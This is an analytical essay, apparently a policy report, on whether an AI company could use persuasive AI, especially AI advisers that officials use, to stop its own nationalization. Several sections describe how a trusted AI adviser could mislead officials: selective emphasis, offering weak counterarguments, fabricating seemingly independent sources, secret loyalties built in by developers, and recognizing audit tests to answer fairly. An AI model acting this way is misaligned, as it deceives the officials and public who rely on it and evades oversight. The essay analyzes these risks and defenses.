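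The election experiments showed that a chatbot can persuade people even when they know it intends to. But the candidates did not own those chatbots, and nobody's control of a company depended on the result. Officials might discount an argument less for its source if the AI helped a human write it, since they would then judge the human sender as they normally do. They might discount it even less if they consulted the AI as they would a staffer.

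How much superhuman persuasion could achieve depends on why the human lobbyists failed. If legislators were too busy to read the material, an AI that answered their questions clearly and immediately might do much better. If they distrusted the sender, greater skill would help little. The first experiment by Camp and colleagues does not rule out an effect of up to about 3 points for the advocate. If an AI were roughly one and a half times as effective as the advocate, as AI was compared with elite debaters, that upper limit would rise to 4 or 5 points. This comparison is loose because the two kinds of experiment use different scales, but an AI that is much better than people at persuading strangers could still add little for a sender whom officials heavily discount.

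### From minor bills to nationalization

Nearly all the measures in these experiments were minor. Few newspapers follow college funding or tax reminder letters, and in the Southern legislature no lobbyist had registered to represent veterans, so the staffer's briefing filled a gap. A proposal to nationalize an AI firm would attract reporters, rival lobbyists, party leaders and agency experts. Bergan expects calls from constituents to have less effect on publicized and polarizing issues. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on an issue as prominent as Obamacare.

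Votes in Congress provide similar evidence, though about donations rather than arguments. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2023) examined 647 votes in the House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. Members who had received more money from interest groups opposed to their constituents' position were more likely to vote against those constituents. The link was significantly stronger when disasters or mass shootings had drawn attention away from politics. A representative who wants to do a firm a favor, for whatever reason, will find it easier when few voters are watching.

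Party conflict would make persuasion harder. The California dinners worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, and the staffer's briefings worked best on those already inclined to agree. Both Bernie Sanders and Trump officials have shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, so nationalization does not yet divide the parties neatly. But once party leaders had committed to nationalization, an official who sided with the firm might have to defy them as well as change position.

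These experiments might understate what lobbying can do. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, lobbyists approached legislators after others had drafted the bills, and asked many of them for public support. The researchers suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when a few people decide what goes on the agenda and how to word it. An AI firm would also have more to offer than a lobbyist for a college, because it knows things about its own models that the government needs to know. Officials deciding whether to nationalize the firm might want that information badly enough to listen to a source they distrusted, and then have their own experts check it.

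A firm would probably be most persuasive about the less conspicuous forms of soft nationalization, such as the terms of a security contract or the wording of a testing rule. These can matter a great deal to a company while attracting little public attention, and often only a few officials settle them. Those officials would still know who was asking, but fewer people would be watching them, and they would have less reason to fear the consequences of agreeing. The firm would have none of these advantages in opposing a bill to take its shares.

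## Influence through the AI advisers that officials use

An AI adviser is an AI system that officials or their staff use for summaries, research, drafting or advice. Officials who would never meet an AI firm's lobbyist may still use its AI adviser every day. If that adviser summarizes the bill to nationalize the firm and drafts the memo about it, the firm has a kind of access that lobbyists rarely get. The firm may also face less distrust than lobbyists do, because officials may see a helpful assistant as more like a legislative staffer than an advocate. A staffer's briefings appeared to win support for bills when an advocate's did not.

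### How a trusted adviser could mislead

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* explains how this influence could develop. It imagines a future AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and wants officials to believe something false. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Officials adopt the AI because it saves them work, and soon it sorts and summarizes much of what reaches them.
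2. Its advice keeps proving right on many subjects, sometimes after the official has rejected it.
3. The official comes to depend on it. Checking every answer takes time, and people who check lose ground to people who don't.
4. On the subject where the AI wants to mislead, it emphasizes the evidence for one side. When the official asks for counterarguments, it supplies the weakest ones.
5. Other sources seem to confirm its claim, but they depend on the same AI.

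In the essay's story, an AI falsely calls a politician's adviser disloyal. The politician sees several sources that seem to agree. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser missing work, a think tank publishes charts attacking the adviser's record, and constituents send angry emails. But the AI produced the think tank's report and some of the emails.

If an official thinks a claim is 50 percent likely, and each source is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false, three independent reports should raise the official's estimate to 89 percent. If all three came from one system, they amount to one report and should raise it only to 67 percent, but an official who doesn't know about the common origin will still raise it to 89 percent.

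The essay claims only that such an AI could persuade people of something slightly outside normal opinion, not of something plainly false like 1 + 1 = 3. That would be enough for a firm facing nationalization, since many officials and economists already think government ownership would be a mistake.

One reader objected that politicians have always had technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that these advisers' influence hasn't destroyed any democracies. The author replied that a human adviser reaches few decision makers, who still do most of the thinking themselves, whereas an AI could advise many at once and choose what each one reads. In the end, the two largely agreed that officials would be tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI, though the reader would not call this persuasion. How much an AI adviser could help a firm therefore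 depends mostly on how much officials let AI do for them.

### How much officials already use AI

The US military has gone furthest in adopting AI chatbots. The Pentagon opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about 500,000 were using generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

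A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another senior official. Both figures are more than half of the workforce. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where officials would probably discuss taking over an AI company.

Congress is more cautious. Senate staff may use ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for official work. Chen (2026) explains in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that the Senate bars tools that can search its internal drives, email or chats on their own. An aide therefore has to choose what to show the AI, which makes it harder for the AI to control what the office sees.

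In the year to the end of March 2026, about nine of every ten dollars that House offices visibly spent on AI went to ChatGPT. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC analysis of House records for this figure. The analysis also found that Democrats spent the most. Spending is a loose measure of use, since the records may not show tools that are free or bundled with other software. In June, a House committee held a hearing on AI-enabled policy analysis at the Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan briefings members of both parties rely on.

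Pentagon officials also boast of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Gemini could therefore help write a Pentagon report on the risks of nationalizing AI companies, and a Senate aide could then ask Gemini to summarize it. If Gemini were biased for or against nationalization, the summary might seem to confirm the report, although the same model had shaped both.

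The president has used an AI adviser too. According to TIME, Donald Trump met Musk at the White House in December 2025 and spent hours putting questions to Grok. He asked, for example, what people in Venezuela would think if US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) reports that Grok predicted many would celebrate. People celebrated in the streets after the raid a month later, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was "ingenious."

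The story comes from anonymous officials, but it closely matches the essay's second step. It also shows how little an AI may have to do to earn trust, since many human analysts could have made the same prediction about an unpopular dictator. Grok's owner was in the room, and knowing who owned it apparently didn't put Trump off.

Other governments use the same few suppliers. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in a three-month trial in late 2024. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologized because his force had relied on an error by Copilot when it recommended keeping Israeli fans away from a soccer match. The force's evidence included an earlier match in Britain that never took place. Nobody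 had set out to deceive the police. An invented match is easy to check, but a one-sided selection of true facts would be much harder to notice.

### Whether people trust automated advice too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, is called algorithm aversion. Influencing officials through their AI advisers works best if the officials have automation bias and keep it when the stakes are high.

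In a 2024 experiment by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries performed a military task, identifying aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Senior officials who have started using chatbots but have never studied how they work may belong to the group with a little knowledge, while the specialists who advise them on AI policy probably don't.

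In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Two groups of Dutch citizens and a group of 1,345 civil servants all showed no sign of following the algorithm more readily than the expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. But even if officials trusted the firm's AI only as much as a human expert, it would have more influence than a lobbyist.

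In both sets of experiments, people received single pieces of advice from an unfamiliar system, whereas the essay describes trust that grows over months of good results. No experiment has followed national-security officials for that long. Near misses in real operations suggest that the military can rely on AI too much. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that Democratic Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia blamed AI for a case in which US forces prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. They wrote that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China."

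There is also evidence that an AI assistant can change political opinions without being told to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Half of the 12 policy topics concerned AI chatbots themselves, such as how much they should resemble humans. On those topics, answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with 0.9 on other political issues.

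These figures include changes of opinion in either direction and the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, so they can't be compared with the persuasive effects in earlier experiments. But they suggest that people's opinions about AI policy are fairly easy to change, even when people are asking for information. The eight-week experiment on universal basic income suggests the opposite, though its assistant had few chances to bring up the subject.

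### What changes when the firm gives the instructions

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is about an AI that has its own aims or that someone, such as a foreign state, has tampered with. Its argument needs fewer doubtful assumptions if the firm itself gives the AI its instructions. The AI then only has to do what its developer wants, and its many copies don't have to conspire because they all have the same instructions or training.

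The reader who compared AI with technical advisers expected developers to control what their models say on the biggest issues, which would limit the damage a misaligned AI could do. That safeguard fails if the developer itself wants to mislead officials, because it can use the same control to do so.

But the firm would face problems that a misaligned AI would not. People would have to plan the scheme and keep it secret, and they could be held responsible for it. The firm might also have little control over the copy of its model that a government uses. If a department writes the standing instructions for its own chatbot, the firm can't quietly add to them and would have to build the slant in through training.

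Forethought's report on coups calls the most serious version of this a secret loyalty. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users and the law but secretly advances the interests of a small group, as a human spy would. The most likely source, according to the report, is the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive could have AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors. If AI had already replaced most of the company's researchers, perhaps no other human would know.

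Researchers have already built "sleeper agents," experimental models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought expects secret loyalties in AI systems to be very hard to detect, especially if the AI company's technology is far ahead of its overseers'. Its report mainly covers military systems that might take part in a coup. A loyalty that appeared only as a slight preference in policy memos could be even harder to detect, because no single memo would prove it.

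A slant could also arise without anyone planning it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, the head of OpenAI described a worry about AI models that "accidentally take over the world." If everyone talks to the same model, Altman said, it might subtly convince them of something that nobody intended. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because he had found as a professor that people are hard to persuade. With an unplanned slant, there would be no plan to leak, but the slant would help a firm only if it happened to favor private ownership.

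Firms don't fully control the opinions their models express either. In February 2025 users shared screenshots of Grok answers stating that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Fortune (2025) noted that Grok had given answers hostile to its maker several times, and xAI had to patch the problem. An AI adviser could likewise embarrass its supplier by recommending nationalization.

### Suspicion, rivals and exposure

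Officials might distrust an AI's advice about its own maker, and some have already shown this kind of suspicion. In July 2025, a senator objected to a $200 million Pentagon contract for Grok days after the chatbot praised Hitler, and more than 30 civic groups have urged the government to stop using Grok. Agencies still kept adopting it, and Wilkinson lists the Treasury Department and the Department of Health and Human Services among its users.

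Mild suspicion would reduce the AI's influence less than one might expect. In the earlier example, an adviser warned that nationalization would make a firm's models easier to steal, and an official's estimate of that danger rose from 50 percent to 75 percent. If the official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the adviser is biased and would give the warning whether or not it was true, the estimate should still rise to 68 percent. If the official puts the chance of bias at 50 percent, the estimate should rise to 59 percent.

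The firm could also slant its AI's answers to questions that don't mention ownership. Officials might ask how far behind China is, whether government data centers are secure, or how many engineers leave when a company changes hands. Slanted answers to these questions would favor the firm without reminding officials of its interests, but they would affect the final decision less because officials would have to draw the conclusion themselves.

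Using several suppliers is another protection, which Forethought recommends for critical systems. The Pentagon's platform and the Senate each offer three chatbots, so an official can put the same question to competing models. But officials in a hurry may ask only one, and the products can be less independent than they look. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT, two of the Senate's three chatbots, may have similar biases.

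According to the essay, one AI probably would not reliably expose another, because it would need both a motive to do so and access to what the other had said. Officials who saw two AIs disagree might also dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake, or start to trust one of them more. A rival might welcome a takeover of the leading firm, but no AI company has an obvious reason to correct a slant against nationalizing the whole industry.

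An AI firm can also lose its position as a government supplier. In September Anthropic's Claude was not among the models on GenAI.mil, so Anthropic could not have used that platform to influence the Pentagon. A government considering taking over a company may well stop relying on its software first, leaving the firm unable to influence officials through that software when it needed to.

Employees or users could expose the scheme, and xAI's experience suggests that crude interference soon comes to light. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation (techyes, *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*). xAI reversed the change and blamed it on an employee who had come from OpenAI.

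That May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, including the renaming of a streaming service. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this lasted several hours. In both cases, many members of the public were using the chatbot and could compare its answers. Fewer people would see the answers that officials received on a classified network. We also know only about the slants that someone noticed, so these cases can't show how often a subtler one would go unnoticed.

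If a firm's AI misled officials, government records might contain thousands of examples, which could help investigators later. The National Archives tells agencies to keep the AI prompts and answers they rely on to make decisions, although each agency judges for itself when this applies. Raskin and Garcia argue that Trump's exchanges with Grok are presidential records, which belong to the public.

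Getting caught would badly damage the firm. Altman told Cowen that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, it would probably be "catastrophic" for users' trust. Slanting advice to the government about the company's own future would be a much greater betrayal, and officials who discovered it could be persuaded to take the company over. A firm about to lose everything might still accept the risk, but one facing only stricter rules would have more to lose by cheating.

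### Measuring a slant from outside

A government can test the models it uses without waiting for a leak. Suppose auditors ask two models to write 400 memos each on whether to nationalize an AI company. One recommends against it in 50 percent of the memos and the other in 60 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the test would reveal a difference that nobody could see by reading a single memo.

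It's harder to decide which model is slanted, if either is. Hewitt and colleagues suggest using deliberative polls as a standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue and questions experts, and researchers record how opinions change. Hewitt's team found that conversations with the AI models tended to move people in the same direction as the polls did, while the control group showed no such pattern. This is reassuring about the six models, and a model that consistently pushed people the other way would stand out.

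The method would probably miss a slant on a single subject. The benchmark covers 65 proposals, so a model could mislead people about one of them and still match the polls closely overall. Auditors would need a deliberative poll on nationalization and would have to test the version of the model that officials use. An AI with a secret loyalty might also recognize the test and answer fairly. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine a model's training data and training code as well as its answers.

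### What company policies and laws require

OpenAI's safety framework no longer covers persuasion, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework now includes a warning level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. This is closer to the danger described here, but Google DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and the policy mainly covers misuse by others.

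The documents that describe how models should behave are more relevant. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out steering users toward an agenda, including by selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 goes further on conflicts of interest, giving Anthropic's interests no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. A model that followed either document would be useless for this scheme. But the companies write these rules and can change them, and outsiders have limited ways to check whether training has followed them.

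Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. However, a one-sided summary made up of true statements might not count as deceptive, and authorities would have to show that keeping a company private caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, which could include the assistants with the most influence on a decision to nationalize.

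The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to assess major risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it.

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order was aimed at political bias, and the current administration might not consider a preference for private ownership of AI companies to be bias. Agencies could address the problem more directly through contracts that prohibit a model from favoring its supplier's interests and give the agency the right to inspect how the supplier trained it.

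## From persuaded individuals to a stopped decision

A firm could persuade several officials and still be nationalized, because governments decide such matters through votes, orders and court rulings. The argument's fourth premise is that changing individual minds stops the decision. The fifth is that rivals, exposure and turnover of officials do not undo the effect. Both premises depend on how many people must agree before the state can act and how often supporters of a takeover can try again.

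### Veto points

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls these "veto players" and compares countries by counting them. An ordinary US law has three: the House, the Senate and the president, although a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the president. Greece has one, its parliament. Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that existing policy is harder to change the more veto players a country has and the further apart their views are.

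This helps a firm that wants to stop a nationalization law, because supporters have to win in the House, the Senate and the White House, while the firm has to win in only one. The firm would face the same obstacles if it asked Congress for a law protecting it from a takeover.

Bills can also fail before anyone votes on them. Tsebelis recalls that congressional committees proposed so many contradictory changes to the Clinton administration's health plan that its supporters gave up. A nationalization bill would go through committees too, and a firm's AI could supply each of them with different objections and amendments. Their members might abandon the bill even if they still believed the government should own the company.

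Research on ordinary lobbying suggests that lobbyists do best at keeping bills off the agenda. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of which organizations supported or opposed each bill. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when it was against them. It did not win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Lobbyists may choose to oppose bills that are already in trouble, so lobbying may not account for all of this link. Keeping a bill off the agenda would also be harder if party leaders wanted it there.

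Counting veto players can overstate a firm's chances of stopping a seizure. If the House and the president both want one, a Senate whose views lie between theirs is no extra obstacle. To block the seizure there, the firm would have to move the Senate well away from the other two. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers while a Republican is president, which normally makes new laws harder to pass. But the parties may be closer on this subject than on most, since both have members who support public stakes in AI companies.

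### What a shift in opinion does to a vote

The Senate's rules protect a firm more than a simple-majority rule would. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill by filibuster. Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that Democrats will be four votes short of 60 in the new Senate. If all 56 Democrats supported a bill to seize the firm and at least 41 of the 44 Republicans opposed it, the Republicans could block it without the firm having to change anyone's mind.

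Budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule and can pass with 51 votes, but their contents are strictly limited. Those limits might more easily allow a bill that pays for shares in a company than one that takes control of it. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, has not said whether he would support that. Trump could still veto bills until January 2029.

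An illustration shows when persuasion would make a difference. Suppose 100 senators each have a level of support for a seizure between 0 and 100, and vote for it if their support is above 50. Their views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them are within 20 points of the average. The number voting for the seizure is then roughly:

votes ≈ 100 × Φ((average support − 50) ÷ 20)

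Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If average support is 60, about 69 senators vote for the seizure. A firm that lowers everyone's support by 10 points cuts the count to 50 votes, short of the 60 needed, and the bill fails. If average support is 80, the same 10 points cut the count only from 93 to 84, and the bill passes. To bring the count below 60, the firm would have to lower support by about 5 points in the first case and 25 in the second.

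The AI models that beat champion debaters moved people by about 13 points immediately, but only 1.9 points remained months later. The field experiments on officials give reason to doubt that senators would respond the same way. If they did, the immediate effect would cut the first Senate's 69 votes for the bill to 44, but the effect remaining months later would cut them only to 66, still enough to pass it.

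Real senators also cluster by party. Suppose the 56 Democrats average 80 and the 44 Republicans average 20, with a standard deviation of 10 within each party. A 10-point shift would only cut the total from 56 votes to 55, because hardly anyone starts near the middle. In this Senate, nationalization would fall short of the required 60 votes even without the AI's persuasion.

### Decisions that turn on one person

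An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the firm could stop one by persuading the president, without worrying about committees or the Senate's 60-vote threshold. If that fails, the firm may have nobody else to turn to until the order is in force.

Veto points would then protect the order. Congress could pass a law to cancel it, but the president could veto that law, and the firm's allies would need two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Veto points therefore help the firm only while it prefers the status quo. Once officials have some control over a company, the same veto points make that control hard to remove.

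Nvidia's experience shows that persuading a president can change policy, but that the result can be fragile. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by the following May, and that Nvidia later said it had halted shipments.

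### The steel seizure

A president's order can also fail in court, as Truman's seizure of the steel mills did in 1952. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for April 9. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), nearly all weapons needed steel, so Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger national defense and that the government had to seize the mills to keep them running.

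The companies sued at once. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts that a government lawyer told the court the seizure rested on the president's inherent powers and not on any statute. Judge Pine ruled the seizure unconstitutional. On June 2 the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, with Justice Hugo Black writing the main opinion, according to Annenberg Classroom.

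The steel companies had to convince judges that the seizure was illegal, and they had a strong case. They did not need to convince Truman that it was unwise. A persuasive AI might help a firm write its briefs, but the steel companies won without one. Judges also hear both sides and publish their reasons, so other lawyers can look for mistakes in an argument that seemed convincing in court.

A future firm can't be certain of the same result. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the six justices disagreed about how much power a president has in an emergency, and only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority from the Constitution or a statute. The three dissenters thought the military and economic emergencies justified the steel seizure. A court that feared an AI catastrophe might agree with them. If Congress had authorized the AI firm's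 seizure, the firm would lose its best argument from the steel case and might be left arguing about compensation.

A quick ruling matters more for an AI firm than it did for the steel companies. Nearly eight weeks passed between the strike deadline and the Supreme Court's ruling. The owners of a steel mill can get it back after eight weeks in much the same condition, but officials who controlled an AI company for that long could copy its models. To prevent that, the firm would need a judge to stop the seizure within days.

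### Parliamentary governments

In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a majority in parliament and largely controls which bills it considers. Tsebelis therefore treats the governing party, or each party in a governing coalition, as the main veto player. Where one party governs alone, a firm could end a nationalization plan by convincing the party's leaders, since no one else could pass it. But if the leaders were determined to go ahead, the firm would have few chances to stop them in parliament.

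A coalition government gives the firm more chances to stop the decision. The firm could concentrate on the smallest partner, whose objection might be enough. But Tsebelis points out that a party sometimes lets through a policy it dislikes to avoid a government crisis. The firm would have to make that partner care enough about who owns the firm to risk its place in the government.

Governments can also bypass someone who refuses to cooperate. In the 1980s the French president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign ordinances from a government led by his right-wing opponents. The government introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A firm that relied on one friendly official would be vulnerable if its opponents had another legal route.

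### Ten officials and one adviser

Many decisions about an AI firm would begin in a small group of senior officials. In a second illustration, ten officials all favor a seizure, and the firm's AI has a 10 percent chance of changing each one's mind, independently of the others. If all ten must agree to go ahead, persuading one is enough to block the seizure. The chance of persuading nobody is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the firm has about a 65 percent chance of blocking the seizure.

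If instead any one of the ten can act alone, the firm has to persuade all ten, and it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. This case is plausible because export controls, security contracts and defense orders give different departments their own ways of restricting a company, so winning over the commerce secretary would not stop the Pentagon.

These results assume that each official decides independently. A shared AI adviser breaks that assumption, because the same slanted summary may convince all the officials who read it or none of them. Suppose the adviser has a 10 percent chance of persuading the whole group and otherwise persuades nobody. On average it still persuades one official in ten, but the firm's chance of blocking the seizure is 10 percent under every rule.

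| What it takes to go ahead | Firm's chance of blocking it if officials decide separately | Firm's chance if all follow one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree | 65% | 10% |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.2% | 10% |
| One particular official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the ten can act alone | About 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

A shared adviser would therefore help the firm most where it is otherwise weakest, when many officials can act on their own or a majority is enough. Where all ten officials must agree, the firm would do better if they thought separately, since it needs only one of them to object. Being caught misleading officials would also hurt the firm more if they shared an adviser, because all ten would find out at once.

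The 65 percent figure is probably too optimistic for most groups of officials. In the earlier field experiments, a legislative staffer's briefings raised support for bills by 4 or 5 points. If the firm has a 4 percent chance of persuading each official, its chance of blocking a unanimous decision drops to 34 percent. Cabinet members also rarely have a true veto, because a president can overrule or dismiss them. A persuaded cabinet secretary who resigns in protest may embarrass the president without stopping the seizure.

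### Opposing lobbies and the state's own AI

While a firm argued against a takeover, other companies, unions, activists and agencies would also be trying to persuade officials, some of them with their own AI. In the debater experiments, AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. This suggests that if the two sides' effects simply canceled out, a firm using AI against human experts of that quality would keep an advantage of roughly 5 points. In the illustration with average support of 60, that would leave about 60 senators in favor of the seizure, right at the threshold. If the other side had an equally good AI, all 69 would still favor it.

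Officials could easily get such help by asking a rival's model to answer the firm's memo. Clark quotes Hackenburg and colleagues, who predict that AI that persuades better than experts could give already powerful groups more influence, but could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents if it became cheap and widely available. The second outcome would be bad for a firm whose defense depended on being more persuasive than everyone else.

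The AI industry also disagrees about what it wants from the government. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

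Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

The general election went worse for the industry. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The crypto industry spent even more and did little better. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

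It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so many of these candidates might have lost whoever supported them. Buying advertisements is also different from having an AI answer a senator's questions. But the results could weaken the industry's influence in Washington. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that crypto groups' influence in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of their spending, and that the losses have greatly reduced their dominance. According to Stan, Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

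### Voters and new officials

An election can replace the officials a firm has persuaded, and the November midterms replaced many. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. A company that had spent two years winning over Republican committee leaders would have to start again with Democrats in January. Some of its arguments might still work, but the new leaders would have voters' anger about AI in mind.

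The change of control also makes exposure more likely. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. Committees could subpoena a firm's messages to officials and its instructions to the AI that helped write them. Ordinary lobbying might survive such scrutiny, but a secret campaign to manipulate officials probably would not.

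Polls suggest that many voters would support a partial takeover. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,690 adults about Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. When the question did not mention Sanders, 69 percent supported the plan, including 59 percent of Republicans. When it named him, 64 percent supported it, including 48 percent of Republicans.

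This support may be less firm than it looks. Most people probably hadn't thought much about who should own AI companies, and AI has been most persuasive on unfamiliar policies. Respondents also didn't hear arguments against the plan, such as the cost of compensating shareholders. Just mentioning Sanders lowered Republican support by 11 points, so a long fight between the parties could lower it much further.

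General distrust of the industry looks more stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI in June and July 2026, up from 65 percent in February and March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) puts the share who held that view in October at 64 percent. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52 percent of voters saw big technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47 percent thought the opposite. In 2019, 58 percent had named big government and 35 percent big technology companies.

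People also doubt what AI companies say about policy. Only 9 percent of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulation were a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Forty-nine percent said the government should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15 percent said the companies should. Officials who side with a company against public opinion would need a good explanation for voters, and the company's AI could help them write it.

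Some politicians may see a takeover as an opportunity. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) urges Democratic presidential candidates to campaign on nationalizing AI. It reports a poll, commissioned by its author, in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. A candidate who took this advice would have a strong reason to resist the firm's arguments, however good they were.

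### Whether power works like an efficient market

Some people doubt that being more persuasive could protect anyone for long, because they think power works like an efficient stock market, where traders act on any known advantage so quickly that nobody can keep profiting from it. If a firm began winning every argument in Washington, its rivals would notice, copy its methods, warn officials or form an alliance against it. People can also become suspicious as soon as something seems odd, whereas a weakness in software remains until someone fixes it.

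The usual reply is that dictators won power with human abilities, so a more capable AI could too. Their success shows that people don't always push back in time, but not that an advantage would last once opponents knew about it and had similar tools.

People also have to know what is happening before they can push back. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that voters, the media and others who have power now will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Its fictional scenario describes how they might fail. The US government puts AI development under a council of officials and executives, and a company called Apex AI supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told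 that the merger is good for the country, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

In that story, the state has already taken considerable control of AI development, but Apex still gets its way because everyone relies on advice from it or from the company it wants to merge with. The market for power fails because nobody has an independent source of information. By contrast, the United States in late 2026 has several competing AI suppliers, a hostile opposition and journalists looking for stories about AI companies.

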